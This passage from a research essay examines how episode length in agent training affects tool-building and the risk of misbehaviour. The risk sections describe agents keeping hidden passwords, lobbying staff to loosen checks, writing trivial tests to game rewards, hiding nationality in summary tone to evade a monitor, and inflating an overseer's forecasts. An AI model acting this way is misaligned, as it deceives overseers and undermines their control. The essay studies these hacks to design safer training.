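Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the tasks are so similar that the agent writes most of the useful functions in the first task. It therefore earns most of its reward for writing functions there, and in later tasks it is rewarded mainly for using them. The other is that the libraries differ more between attempts as the chain gets longer. GRPO compares eight attempts at the same task, but by the third task each attempt may have a different set of functions, so a high score may reflect a good library more than good work on that task.

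In the formula for longer chains, a task earns one point whether one or two later successful tasks use its functions. Adding a third task therefore makes reuse more likely but doesn't increase the reward for a tool that is used more often. So the experiment is a poor test of whether longer episodes encourage tools that need many uses to break even.

### Separate credit for writing skills

SkillRise, which Lu and colleagues published in July 2026, gives separate credit for solving a task and for writing skills. The model works through three related tasks, ordered from easy to hard, and rewrites its skill document after each of the first two. For the task in position i,

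credit for solving = r_i

credit for rewriting the document = γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

where r is the reward for each task and γ is the cross-task discount, which they set to 0.6. If the second and third tasks both succeed, the document written after the first task earns 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96. Training compares each credit only with the credits that other attempts earned at the same position and for the same kind of work.

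This creates two incentivized episodes of different lengths within one run. The document gets credit from up to two tasks ahead, while the solving steps get credit only from the current task. If the agent ran an extra test during the first task to learn something worth writing down, the steps used for that test would get no credit from later tasks. A ledger agent that wrote its helper in the middle of a task would still have a per-task objective, even though it was training on a sequence of three tasks.

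Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same number of task attempts per update for SkillRise and its competitors.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Best competing method | SkillRise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 79.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| WebShop (a simulated online store) | 75.8% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 42.2% | 46.1% | 54.6% |

The skill document accounts for only part of this advantage. On ALFWorld, a version trained on the same three-task sequences without a document ended about three points behind SkillRise in training reward, and GRPO ended more than six points behind. Practice on grouped tasks seems to have helped about as much as passing skills from one task to the next. Lu and colleagues attribute the test results to routines that the model absorbed into its parameters, which fits what happened when Wang and colleagues emptied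 SAGE's library.

SkillRise also did better when it was given more related tasks in a row. On 128 ALFWorld test tasks, the agent solved 83.6% when the tasks were divided into sequences of two and 87.5% when they were divided into sequences of six, twice the length used in training. The competing methods showed no lasting improvement with longer sequences. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the document keeps improving along the sequence.

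A simpler explanation could also be that longer sequences have a smaller share of tasks that start with an empty document. The first task in every sequence starts with one, and first tasks make up half of the test in sequences of two but only about a sixth in sequences of six. If the document raised success by 12 points as soon as it existed and never improved, the average would rise by the same four points. The gain is also only five more successes out of 128.

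### How many later tasks a discount counts

With a discount of 0.6, a skill's value on later tasks adds up to at most 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 undiscounted tasks, even if the skill stays useful forever.

SkillRise doesn't penalize the agent for writing, so any document that raises later success is worth writing. If the reward subtracted the tokens used, the discount could make some tools not worth writing. Suppose the ledger agent has such a reward and writes its tools between tasks, as SkillRise's agent does. The helper for one supplier takes 5,000 tokens to write and saves 4,500 in each later task, so it needs 1.1 later tasks to break even. The general helper takes 20,000 and saves 4,200, so it needs 4.8.

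| Cross-task discount | Later tasks counted in a three-task sequence | Later tasks counted in an endless sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 9 |
| 1 (no discount) | 2 | no limit |

At a discount of 0.6, the helper for one supplier is worth writing in an endless sequence but falls just short in a three-task one. The general helper isn't close in either. Even if the agent wrote it at the start of the first task and used it there, it would still need 3.8 later tasks to break even. Writing it between tasks is worthwhile only if the discount is at least 0.83 and the sequence is long enough.

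The discount also affects which skills the agent writes, even when writing them carries no penalty. In SkillRise's three-task sequences, a note that raises success by 10 points in the next task alone earns as much reward as one that raises it by 6.25 points in both later tasks. In an endless sequence, a note that helps in every later task would need to add only 4 points per task to earn the same reward.

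Lu and colleagues tried discounts of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the training rewards ended within about one point of each other. This suggests that SkillRise isn't very sensitive to the discount, but no task was followed by more than two others, so the result is weak evidence about tools that need five tasks to break even. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents trained on repeated attempts at one task, with a similar discount between attempts. Higher values weren't always better, and 0.6 gave some of the best results on WebShop and the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban. However, a second attempt at the same puzzle mostly benefits from information about that puzzle, so the best discount for reusable tools could be quite different.

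### Groups of ten

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains on much longer sequences. A frozen model does the tasks, and after each one the model being trained, the curator, can add, revise or delete skill files. On ALFWorld and WebShop, the curator trains on groups of ten related tasks, and its main reward is the average success rate from the second task to the tenth, with no discount. A skill written after the first task can therefore earn credit in nine later tasks, more than the 4.8 that the ledger's general helper needs.

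Qwen3-8B succeeded on 47.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with the trained curator. The trained curator also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 66.4% to 80.2%, although it had never trained with that model.

The curator's behavior changed as one would expect from longer episodes. Early in training, it mostly added narrow skills for particular tasks. Later, it revised existing skills more often, and the library contained more general strategies, such as checking results and planning fallbacks. But the reward also included a score from another model that was instructed to favor abstract and reusable skills, so the length of the group may have contributed little to the change.

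Longer groups make it harder to tell which action deserves the credit. SkillOS gives every edit in a run the same advantage, including the edit after the tenth task, which no later task can use. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) also trains on ten-task sequences, but reinforces an edit only if it passes two checks. First, a later task must retrieve the edited skill or, if the edit was a deletion, be one that would have retrieved the deleted skill. Second, the agent's actions in such a task must differ noticeably from its actions without any skills.

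Removing both checks lowered success on ALFWorld by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the model doing the tasks. Using the retrieval check alone recovered most of the loss. Ignoring the same share of edits at random did no better than reinforcing them all, so it matters which edits are reinforced.

Even with training on later tasks, many skills go unused. With SkillOS curators, agents retrieved only 48.6% of new or revised skills within the next 20 tasks. With EASE, they retrieved 66.7%, and the library averaged 34 skills, compared with 58 for SkillOS.

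Longer episodes probably make it harder to credit narrow tools correctly but easier to credit general ones. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks, which gives each result a standard deviation of 0.5, and a tool raises its chance of success in one later task by 20 percentage points. If only that task follows, the effect is 0.4 standard deviations. If nine tasks follow and the tool still helps with only one, the total number of successes has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the effect shrinks to 0.13 standard deviations. But a tool that adds 20 points in all nine tasks raises the total by 1.8, or 1.2 standard deviations. This calculation treats the results as independent and ignores the other edits in the run, which add more noise.

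Neither SkillOS nor EASE compares training on groups of different lengths. Among these methods, only SAGE makes that comparison, between two tasks and three, and its reward doesn't increase with the number of uses.

Long sequences also take more time and computation to train on. The agent can't start the second task until it has finished the first, and Wang and colleagues estimate that chains of two tasks roughly double the time needed for the same number of attempts. Each update in EASE uses 32 sequences of ten tasks, with eight attempts at each sequence, so 2,560 task runs produce only 256 overall rewards. Training SkillOS on 16 H100 chips took about three days for ALFWorld and five for WebShop.

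### Similar tasks and empty libraries

All four methods group tasks so that a skill from one is likely to help with another. SAGE uses AppWorld's scenarios, and SkillRise uses task families that the benchmarks supply. EASE draws each ALFWorld sequence from one of six task types. For mathematics, which had no such labels, Ouyang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro tag each problem with its topic, required skills, concepts, strategies and common mistakes. They then grouped problems that shared concepts and skills, leaving out pairs that were nearly identical or barely related.

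Grouping related tasks helps. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the SkillOS curator on random sequences instead, its success rate on ALFWorld dropped from 61.2% to 57.3%. That was still above the untrained curator's 53.1%, so training on unrelated tasks still helped somewhat.

Stretching the episode may teach the agent to expect too much reuse. If every training episode contains two tasks from the same supplier, writing a helper at the first statement is always right. An agent with that habit would waste tokens in the earlier example, where only one of ten suppliers returns. Developers could mix in a realistic proportion of suppliers who never return, but they would need to know that proportion.

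Grouping also makes it easier to find the right tool. In SAGE's main test, the software used scenario labels to give the agent only functions from the same scenario. Matching the wording of the instructions instead worked almost as well, with 60.1% of scenarios solved, because tasks in a scenario are worded similarly. Searching the functions themselves lowered the figure to 56.0%. Companies whose requests vary more in wording might see a bigger drop.

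Each training sequence in these methods also starts with an empty library or document, so the model gets little practice at deciding whether a library with hundreds of tools needs another one. The reset limits which tools training can reward. If the ledger agent trained on three-task sequences with a new supplier in each task, the developers would wipe the library before the general helper broke even, although the helper would break even in a deployment that kept its library.

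*SkillRL* (2026) starts training with 55 skills in the library, 12 of them general and 43 for specific kinds of task. A stronger model writes those skills, so the method mainly teaches the smaller model to use tools it didn't make. Starting a sequence with a library from the agent's own earlier sequences would be closer to real work, but all the attempts that GRPO compares would have to start with the same library. Otherwise some would score higher just because they started with better tools.

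### One very long task

Some tasks are long enough that a tool can save many times the effort of building it before the task ends. Video games are a well-documented example. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue on a public stream. The model finished the game after 813 hours. A second run, with a newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours.

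The agent didn't make its own tools in those runs. According to the description reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), it had two tools, one for finding paths and one for solving boulder puzzles. Both were further copies of Gemini with specialized prompts. Zhang changed the surrounding software during the first run and kept it fixed in the second. Some of the time saved may therefore be due to tools and other improvements that a person built.

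A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, did build a tool in the middle of a game. During a race through Pokémon Crystal, it wrote `press_sequence` to get around a limit on complex button inputs, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*. It finished in 17 days and used 1.88 billion tokens. By then, Gemini 2.5 Pro had won only four badges, and a projection put its finish at 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens. The models differ in too many ways for the race to show how much the tool saved. But a tool that took 20,000 tokens to write, like the ledger's general helper, would be only about 0.001% of Gemini 3 Pro's token total.

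Developers have since made this kind of tool-building a standard feature. *Continual Harness*, by pickuma, describes work by the teams behind Gemini Plays Pokémon and the PokeAgent benchmark in which the model edits the software around it during a run. *Prime Agent* includes a version in which the agent saves useful computations as skills while the model's parameters stay fixed.

These runs show that models can build tools for themselves during a long job. They are only weak evidence that a model gives weight to anything beyond the current task, because a whole game of Pokémon is one task, and an agent optimizing only for that task would have the same reason to write `press_sequence`.

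## What longer episodes add in risk

The break-even rule applies to any work that uses tokens now and saves some in later tasks, including work the agent's developers don't want. For example, the agent could keep a password it should have given up, or work on getting its future entries past the people who check them. A longer episode can make either worthwhile, just as it can make writing a helper worthwhile.

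### The same rule for helpers and passwords

Suppose the company in the ledger example gives the agent a password to its accounting system for one task at a time, and requesting a new one takes 1,000 tokens. The agent could instead use 2,500 tokens to save a hidden copy. A checking program also rejects doubtful entries, and redoing them takes 2,000 tokens per task. The agent could use 11,000 tokens to persuade the staff to loosen the checks. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

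| Investment | Tokens to make | Tokens saved per task | Shortest episode that repays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper for one supplier | 5,000 | 4,500, from the first task | 2 tasks |
| Hidden copy of the password | 2,500 | 1,000, from the second task | 4 tasks |
| General helper | 20,000 | 4,200, from the first task | 5 tasks |
| Looser checks | 11,000 | 2,000, from the second task | 7 tasks |

A developer who lengthens the episode to five tasks to encourage the general helper also makes the hidden password worthwhile. With two-task episodes, only the helper for one supplier is worthwhile under the reward. The order in which these tools become worthwhile depends on the invented figures, and a trick that took little enough effort to set up could save more than that effort within a single task.

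The password saves less if the company might find it. Suppose each later task brings a 5% chance of discovery, and discovery reduces the reward by the equivalent of 10,000 tokens. The expected penalty is 500 tokens per task, so the saving per task falls from 1,000 tokens to 500 and the password needs five later tasks to break even. At a 10% chance the saving is zero, and no episode is long enough for the password to break even. Longer episodes therefore favor an unwanted investment only if the overseers are unlikely enough to catch it.

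But a penalty deters the agent only if it arrives before the episode ends. If the company finds the password a month later, a per-task objective doesn't count the penalty, so a longer episode can also discourage bad behavior. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies a related case, in which agents must stay within a budget to keep operating. It finds that short horizons can make such an agent risk-seeking, while longer ones make it risk-neutral or risk-averse. Someone who cares about the long run may have to lengthen the agent's horizon before it chooses the safer action.

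Turner and colleagues make the much broader conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount factor is close to 1, meaning that later rewards count almost fully. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes this conjecture and objects that wanting to avoid shutdown leads to catastrophe only if the agent thinks it must fully disempower humanity to prevent shutdown. The conjecture also concerns a much longer horizon than current multi-task training uses. With SkillRise's cross-task discount of 0.6, all later tasks together count for at most as much as 1.5 undiscounted tasks.

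### How MONA prevents multi-step reward hacks

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, January 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports experiments on multi-step reward hacks. It defines these as strategies in which at least two steps are needed for the high reward and none of them is enough alone. The hidden password fits this definition, because saving it earns nothing until the agent uses it.

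Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. Leaving out any discount, the agent learns to choose the action at step t that maximizes

r_t + E[r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + … + r_T]

where r_t is the reward for that step, T is the last step and E is the average over what might happen. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with a single term:

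r_t + a_t

Here a_t is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what it leads to. If the overseer sees no point in the first step of a hack, that step earns no approval, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the hack, and the reward it eventually produces doesn't count towards that step.

Farquhar and colleagues also use causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, its reward for that step and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent could therefore still try to make a useless action sound useful.

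In test-driven development, one of three environments used to test the method, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, and it had ten times the weight of the reward for the tests, so the agent could earn more in total by writing easy tests.

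In ten runs with each method, ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that didn't solve the full problem. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same scores, and MONA simply didn't credit the test-writing step with the reward for the code. (The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.)

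In the loan environment, the agent summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary.

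The agent from ordinary training scored above 0.4, and its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It wrote that a Welsh woman had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English woman's extremely low margin needed careful consideration, although their finances were identical. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

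The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where the agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box delivered earns 1 point, and each move that doesn't deliver one loses 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver two. Even if that took ten extra moves, the agent would lose only 0.1 points and gain 1 from the second box.

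*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a neural-network version, based on data the original team released. With ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. However, Farquhar and colleagues report that ordinary training led to the hack in only two of three trials.

The MONA paper also applied MONA training to an agent that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the behavior. This is evidence that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

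MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the agent could skip the easy tests and write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MONA can also stop an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. They recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

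### What happens as the horizon grows

The programming and loan environments have only two steps, so the only possible comparison is between a one-step horizon and the full episode. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 step to all 50, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. The agent behaved well at a one-step horizon when approval was accurate. It needed a longer horizon to do the task properly when approval was noisier, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizon.

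A harder version of the hack used partly transparent boxes, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The table of investments has the same pattern, with the looser checks needing a longer episode than the password. The reason is slightly different, because in the grid the extra moves lose very little reward, and hacking depends on whether the horizon reaches the point where the gain arrives.

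A longer horizon doesn't always produce more reward or more hacking. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. An agent with a short horizon can also carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the early steps happen to earn reward by themselves. They treat the link between longer horizons and multi-step hacking as a rule of thumb, and expect accidental hacks to be much less dangerous than ones the agent is optimizing for.

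Heath's follow-up tested horizons of 1 and 4 with approval from small trained models instead of a perfect overseer. The best of these runs had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run.

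Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for language models, with misbehavior measured at several training horizons. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may get worse in longer tasks, where a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions, but it leaves the question to future work. SAGE compared two-task and three-task chains on success and token use, not misbehavior.

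Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could train separate versions of one model on chains of one, two and five tasks, put something like the temporary password in every chain, and count how often the agent keeps it. Each version would need the same amount of training, because a better-trained agent might find more hacks at any chain length.

### Length in tasks and length in time

The number of tasks in an episode is a poor measure of its risk, because a single task can be far longer than a chain of two. A two-task chain took SAGE's agent only about 24 steps, while Gemini 3 Pro's 17-day Pokémon race was a single task. If developers trained a model on tasks that long, even a per-task objective would leave far more room for multi-step hacks than SAGE's chains do.

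The objection is right about length, but between tasks a company may also check the finished work, withdraw the agent's access or assign the agent to a different customer. If the episode ends there, the agent gains nothing by keeping access afterward, but if it continues into the next task, the agent can be rewarded for keeping a password or for using one customer's data on another customer's job.

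This suggests that a two-task chain can add a risk that one long task doesn't have, even if the chain is much shorter. The size of the risk depends on what happens at the boundary between tasks. SAGE's tasks are similar jobs for simulated users, and the agent has little to keep from them except its functions. An office agent that moves between customers might have many more opportunities to keep other things.

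### Goals that reach past the episode

The hacks described so far benefit the model before the episode ends. Carlsmith is also concerned with "beyond-episode goals", which are about what happens afterwards. A model with such a goal might behave well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. Carlsmith calls this scheming.

Carlsmith considers a model trained on episodes that last a month. Even if its only goal is reward within the month, it has a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would succeed before the month ends. Longer episodes can therefore make a model behave more like a schemer without giving it any goal beyond the episode.

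He also thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a model trained on long episodes gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, and scheming requires the same abilities. More speculatively, such a model may spend more time thinking about what happens after the episode, which gives it more opportunity to start caring about it.

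He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to end up optimizing over the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He says it isn't clear how to justify this. He doubts it helps to argue that an unlimited horizon is simpler to learn than a limited one, since "five minutes" isn't meaningfully simpler than "a month".

The main argument against beyond-episode goals applies to episodes of any length. Nothing that happens after the boundary can affect training, so training never directly rewards a model for caring about it. A month-long episode, for example, puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the next century. If the model gives up reward within the episode for a later gain, training penalizes it, unless the model recognizes this and hides the goal.

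A mild version of this generalization might be useful for tool-making. An agent trained on five-task episodes could learn to write helpers for work it expects next year, which the company would probably welcome. But it could learn to keep passwords for next year in the same way. Carlsmith's argument includes no estimate of how likely either outcome is, and no one has yet measured how these goals vary with episode length.

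Keeping episodes short doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Carlsmith also discusses short episodes where people reward a model for behavior they expect to produce good long-term results. If this works as intended, it deliberately gives the model a goal that extends beyond the episode. Human judgments are also a less precise signal than the results themselves, so they may not separate the intended goal from a similar but harmful one. MONA's far-sighted approval is this kind of reward. It removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but it might still teach the model to care about the distant future.

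Carlsmith thinks that training for long-term goals makes scheming more likely, whether the episodes are long or short. He adds that much long-term work may not need a model with such goals. For example, a model whose only goal is approval for its next suggestion could help someone legally earn a billion dollars within a year, but only if that person can recognize good suggestions. Companies may also find it more profitable to train long-horizon models directly.

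### Incentives that cross the boundary by accident

Developers can also unintentionally reward behavior across an episode boundary. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this with a game like Carlsmith's taking-and-giving example. An agent that cooperates loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point at the next step, but the researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a myopic agent should never cooperate.

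Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method almost never cooperated. The Q-learning results were worse than Carlsmith's account suggests. In the paper, three of the five Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, and only two learned to stop.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the zero discount hadn't changed. Large populations and frequent replacement made cooperation more common. Agents learned to cooperate even when they were selected after every step, based only on that step's reward.

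Krueger and colleagues offer two explanations. First, selection over several steps can favor agents whose earlier actions now increase their reward. Second, even with a single step, an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it is probably receiving the benefit. Selection then favors cooperators based on present reward alone.

A persistent tool library could have the same effect. Suppose a developer runs ten versions of the ledger agent on one supplier's statements, and each version keeps its own library for ten tasks. The developer then replaces the two versions that used the most tokens on the tenth task with copies of the two that used the fewest. A version that wrote the helper earlier uses 1,500 tokens on that task, while one that works by hand uses 6,000. Although the developer scores only the tenth task, selection favors versions that wrote tools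 earlier, and it would also favor a version that had saved the password.

A company that tries several versions of an agent for a month and keeps the best one also selects in this way. The effect is probably weak with only a few versions, since Krueger and colleagues saw it mainly in large populations.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner benefits from its investment. Swapping brought cooperation close to the normal level, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved predictions faster but also changed users' interests more. For tool libraries, the equivalent would be to shuffle the libraries between agents before comparing them.

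Selection can also change the library while the model stays the same. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes methods that use rewards from many episodes to decide which memories to keep or revise. Such a method could keep a note about the password because the note repeatedly saves tokens, even if the agent that wrote it gave no weight to later tasks. The whole system would then optimize over a longer period than the model inside it.

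Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw something similar in a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and their ratings. They ran it for 100 rounds without changing the model's parameters and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when safety collapsed. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings.

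### Harm from reused tools

A saved tool can do harm even if the agent had no bad incentive when writing it. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an archive into a folder and could save a tool for the job. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite something outside the folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of results on the second task were unsafe, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o.

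Some of these failures came from flaws in the tool, and others from unsafe use of a sound tool. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records and then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. A general tool is reused more often, but some of those uses may be in settings where its original assumptions no longer hold.

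*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models and found rates from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. A safety reminder lowered Gemini's rate to 16%, made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised Kimi K2's rate from 40% to 52%. With 25 cases, each case changes the rate by four percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little.

Neither set of figures shows how much of the harm comes from reuse, because an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might make the same mistake. The 2026 report gives a rate of zero before agents could save tools, but that result was almost guaranteed because its measure counts only failures in which the agent reuses a stored tool.

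Longer episodes could reduce some of this harm by giving the agent a reason to test its tools. Suppose the ledger agent has a task with four statements, and its helper contains a mistake that takes an average of 200 tokens per statement to correct. A test that finds the mistake takes 1,000 tokens but saves only 800 in that task. If the episode includes a second task of the same size, the test saves 1,600 and is worth running. This works only for mistakes that lower the reward within the episode. A security hole that nobody exploits or checks for has no effect on the reward, however long the episode is.

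In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a library can carry harm between tasks. They reset everything except the skill library after each task. They tested 21 combinations of agent program and skill-writing method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7, on 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence included nine tasks written by an attacker and nine related but harmless tasks, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session.

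In one example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent finds the saved skill and sends the files again. The new request contains nothing harmful, and the agent handles it safely when it doesn't have the saved skill.

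All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. In 15 combinations, saving skills also made the agent better at the harmless tasks, so a developer who looked only at success might not notice the problem. These results show that saved skills can carry harm into a new session, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. Attackers wrote almost half the tasks, and the researchers built them around weaknesses they had already found to produce unsafe skills.

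Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard, SafeEvolve, on the agent program OpenClaw. SafeEvolve checks each new skill, removes the unsafe parts, and takes risk into account when the agent looks for a skill to reuse. It reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A variant that tests repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them kept success within 1.3 points of the unprotected system and still cut harm by 16 points.

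## Where to draw the boundary

A developer choosing an episode's length weighs the tokens that tools save against the risk that the agent learns to keep passwords or loosen checks. The savings come in jumps, one each time the episode becomes long enough for another tool to break even.

Suppose the company in the ledger example has two kinds of work, with ten tasks of each, and the agent keeps a separate tool library for each kind. All the statements in one kind come from a single supplier, while every task in the other involves a new supplier. With one-task episodes, the agent does everything by hand, which takes 120,000 tokens. With episodes of two to four tasks, the helper for one supplier becomes worthwhile and saves 40,000 tokens. At five tasks, the general helper also becomes worthwhile, and the total saving rises to 62,000 tokens. Longer episodes save no more than that.

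The risk may grow with every added task, because the agent has more chances to benefit from something it shouldn't have kept. If so, a four-task episode is worse than a two-task one, since both save the same number of tokens. The only lengths worth considering are one, two and five tasks.

The table assumes that each task after the first adds a fixed amount to the expected harm from misbehavior over all twenty tasks. Both the amount and the idea that it can be expressed in tokens are invented.

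| Assumed risk cost per added task | Net saving, one-task episodes | Net saving, two-task episodes | Net saving, five-task episodes | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 62,000 | five |
| 5,000 | 0 | 35,000 | 42,000 | five |
| 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 22,000 | two |
| 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | −18,000 | two |
| 50,000 | 0 | −10,000 | −138,000 | one |

Five tasks is the best length if the risk cost of each added task is below about 7,300 tokens, two is best between 7,300 and 40,000, and one is best above 40,000. At $40 per million output tokens, those thresholds are only about $0.29 and $1.60. If an incident would cost the company $10,000, a 1-in-34,000 chance of one for each added task is enough to make two-task episodes better than five-task ones, and a 1-in-6,250 chance is enough to make one-task episodes best. More work would increase the savings, but it would probably also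 give the agent more opportunities to cause an incident.

Nobody has measured that chance, and the risk may not grow steadily with episode length. In the earlier table of investments, the hidden password became worthwhile at four tasks, so a two-task episode would give the agent no reason to keep it. Five-task episodes would then be best only if the company's loss from the hidden password were less than 22,000 tokens. The risk could even fall with length if a longer episode lets a penalty arrive before the boundary.

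A company that can't put a price on an incident can limit episode length instead. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step as large as they can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage in one step. If the company's staff could properly check the work from at most three tasks together, two-task episodes would be the longest worthwhile choice.

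They also describe a mixture of MONA and ordinary training, in which the agent is trained to maximize the next few rewards plus an overseer's estimate of what comes after them. Leaving out discounts, the sum is

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_(t+M) + a_(t+M+1)

where M sets how far ahead training looks. Rewards beyond that point don't count at all, whereas a cross-task discount only makes them count less. With two-task episodes, the ledger agent would have a reason to write the supplier helper without anyone's forecast, and the overseer would only have to estimate the later value of the general one.

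### Paying for a forecast

In the post *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call MONA's reliance on an overseer's estimate "foresight-via-reward". The same approach can reward tool-making without lengthening the episode. When the task ends, an overseer estimates how many later statements the tool will process, multiplies that by the saving per use, and adds the result to the agent's reward.

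In the ledger example, a new helper adds 500 tokens to the first task. A forecast of one later statement is worth 1,500 tokens, so the agent should write the helper if the overseer forecasts even one. The general helper adds 15,800 tokens to the first task, so the agent should write it only if the overseer forecasts at least 12 later statements. Because 27 more statements are coming in both kinds of work, the overseer could underestimate the number by half and one-task episodes would still recover the full 62,000 tokens.

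But a forecast that is right on average can still lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example where only one of ten suppliers returns, the average is 2.9 further statements per supplier, on which a helper would save 4,350 tokens. Writing a helper at the first statement takes 3,500 more tokens than working by hand, so the agent would write one for every supplier and use a total of 69,500 tokens. If the overseer gave credit only after a supplier's second statement, the total would be 39,500. The credit therefore has to account for what the agent could learn by waiting.

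As with MONA, the agent can also try to inflate the overseer's estimate. Each extra statement in the estimate is worth 1,500 tokens, so the agent has a reason to describe a one-time supplier as a regular one. The agent might also write two nearly identical helpers and be rewarded for both, unless the overseer subtracts what existing tools save.

The saving per use is harder to fake, because the overseer can watch the helper process the current statements. In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. Another commenter worries that training would "hack the judges". Shah replies that an overseer who approves a fairly weak agent's wrong click can approve going back at the next step. His reply is less convincing for tools, because by the time a tool turns out to be useless, the agent has already been rewarded for making it.

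### Who should make the forecast

Some ways of making the forecast more accurate bring back the incentives that short episodes remove. In their loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent on one step at a time, but based its approval on the outcome when a frozen model read its summary and made the loan decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Training one step at a time had removed any incentive for the agent to coordinate with its future self, but it could still gain approval by coordinating with the frozen model.

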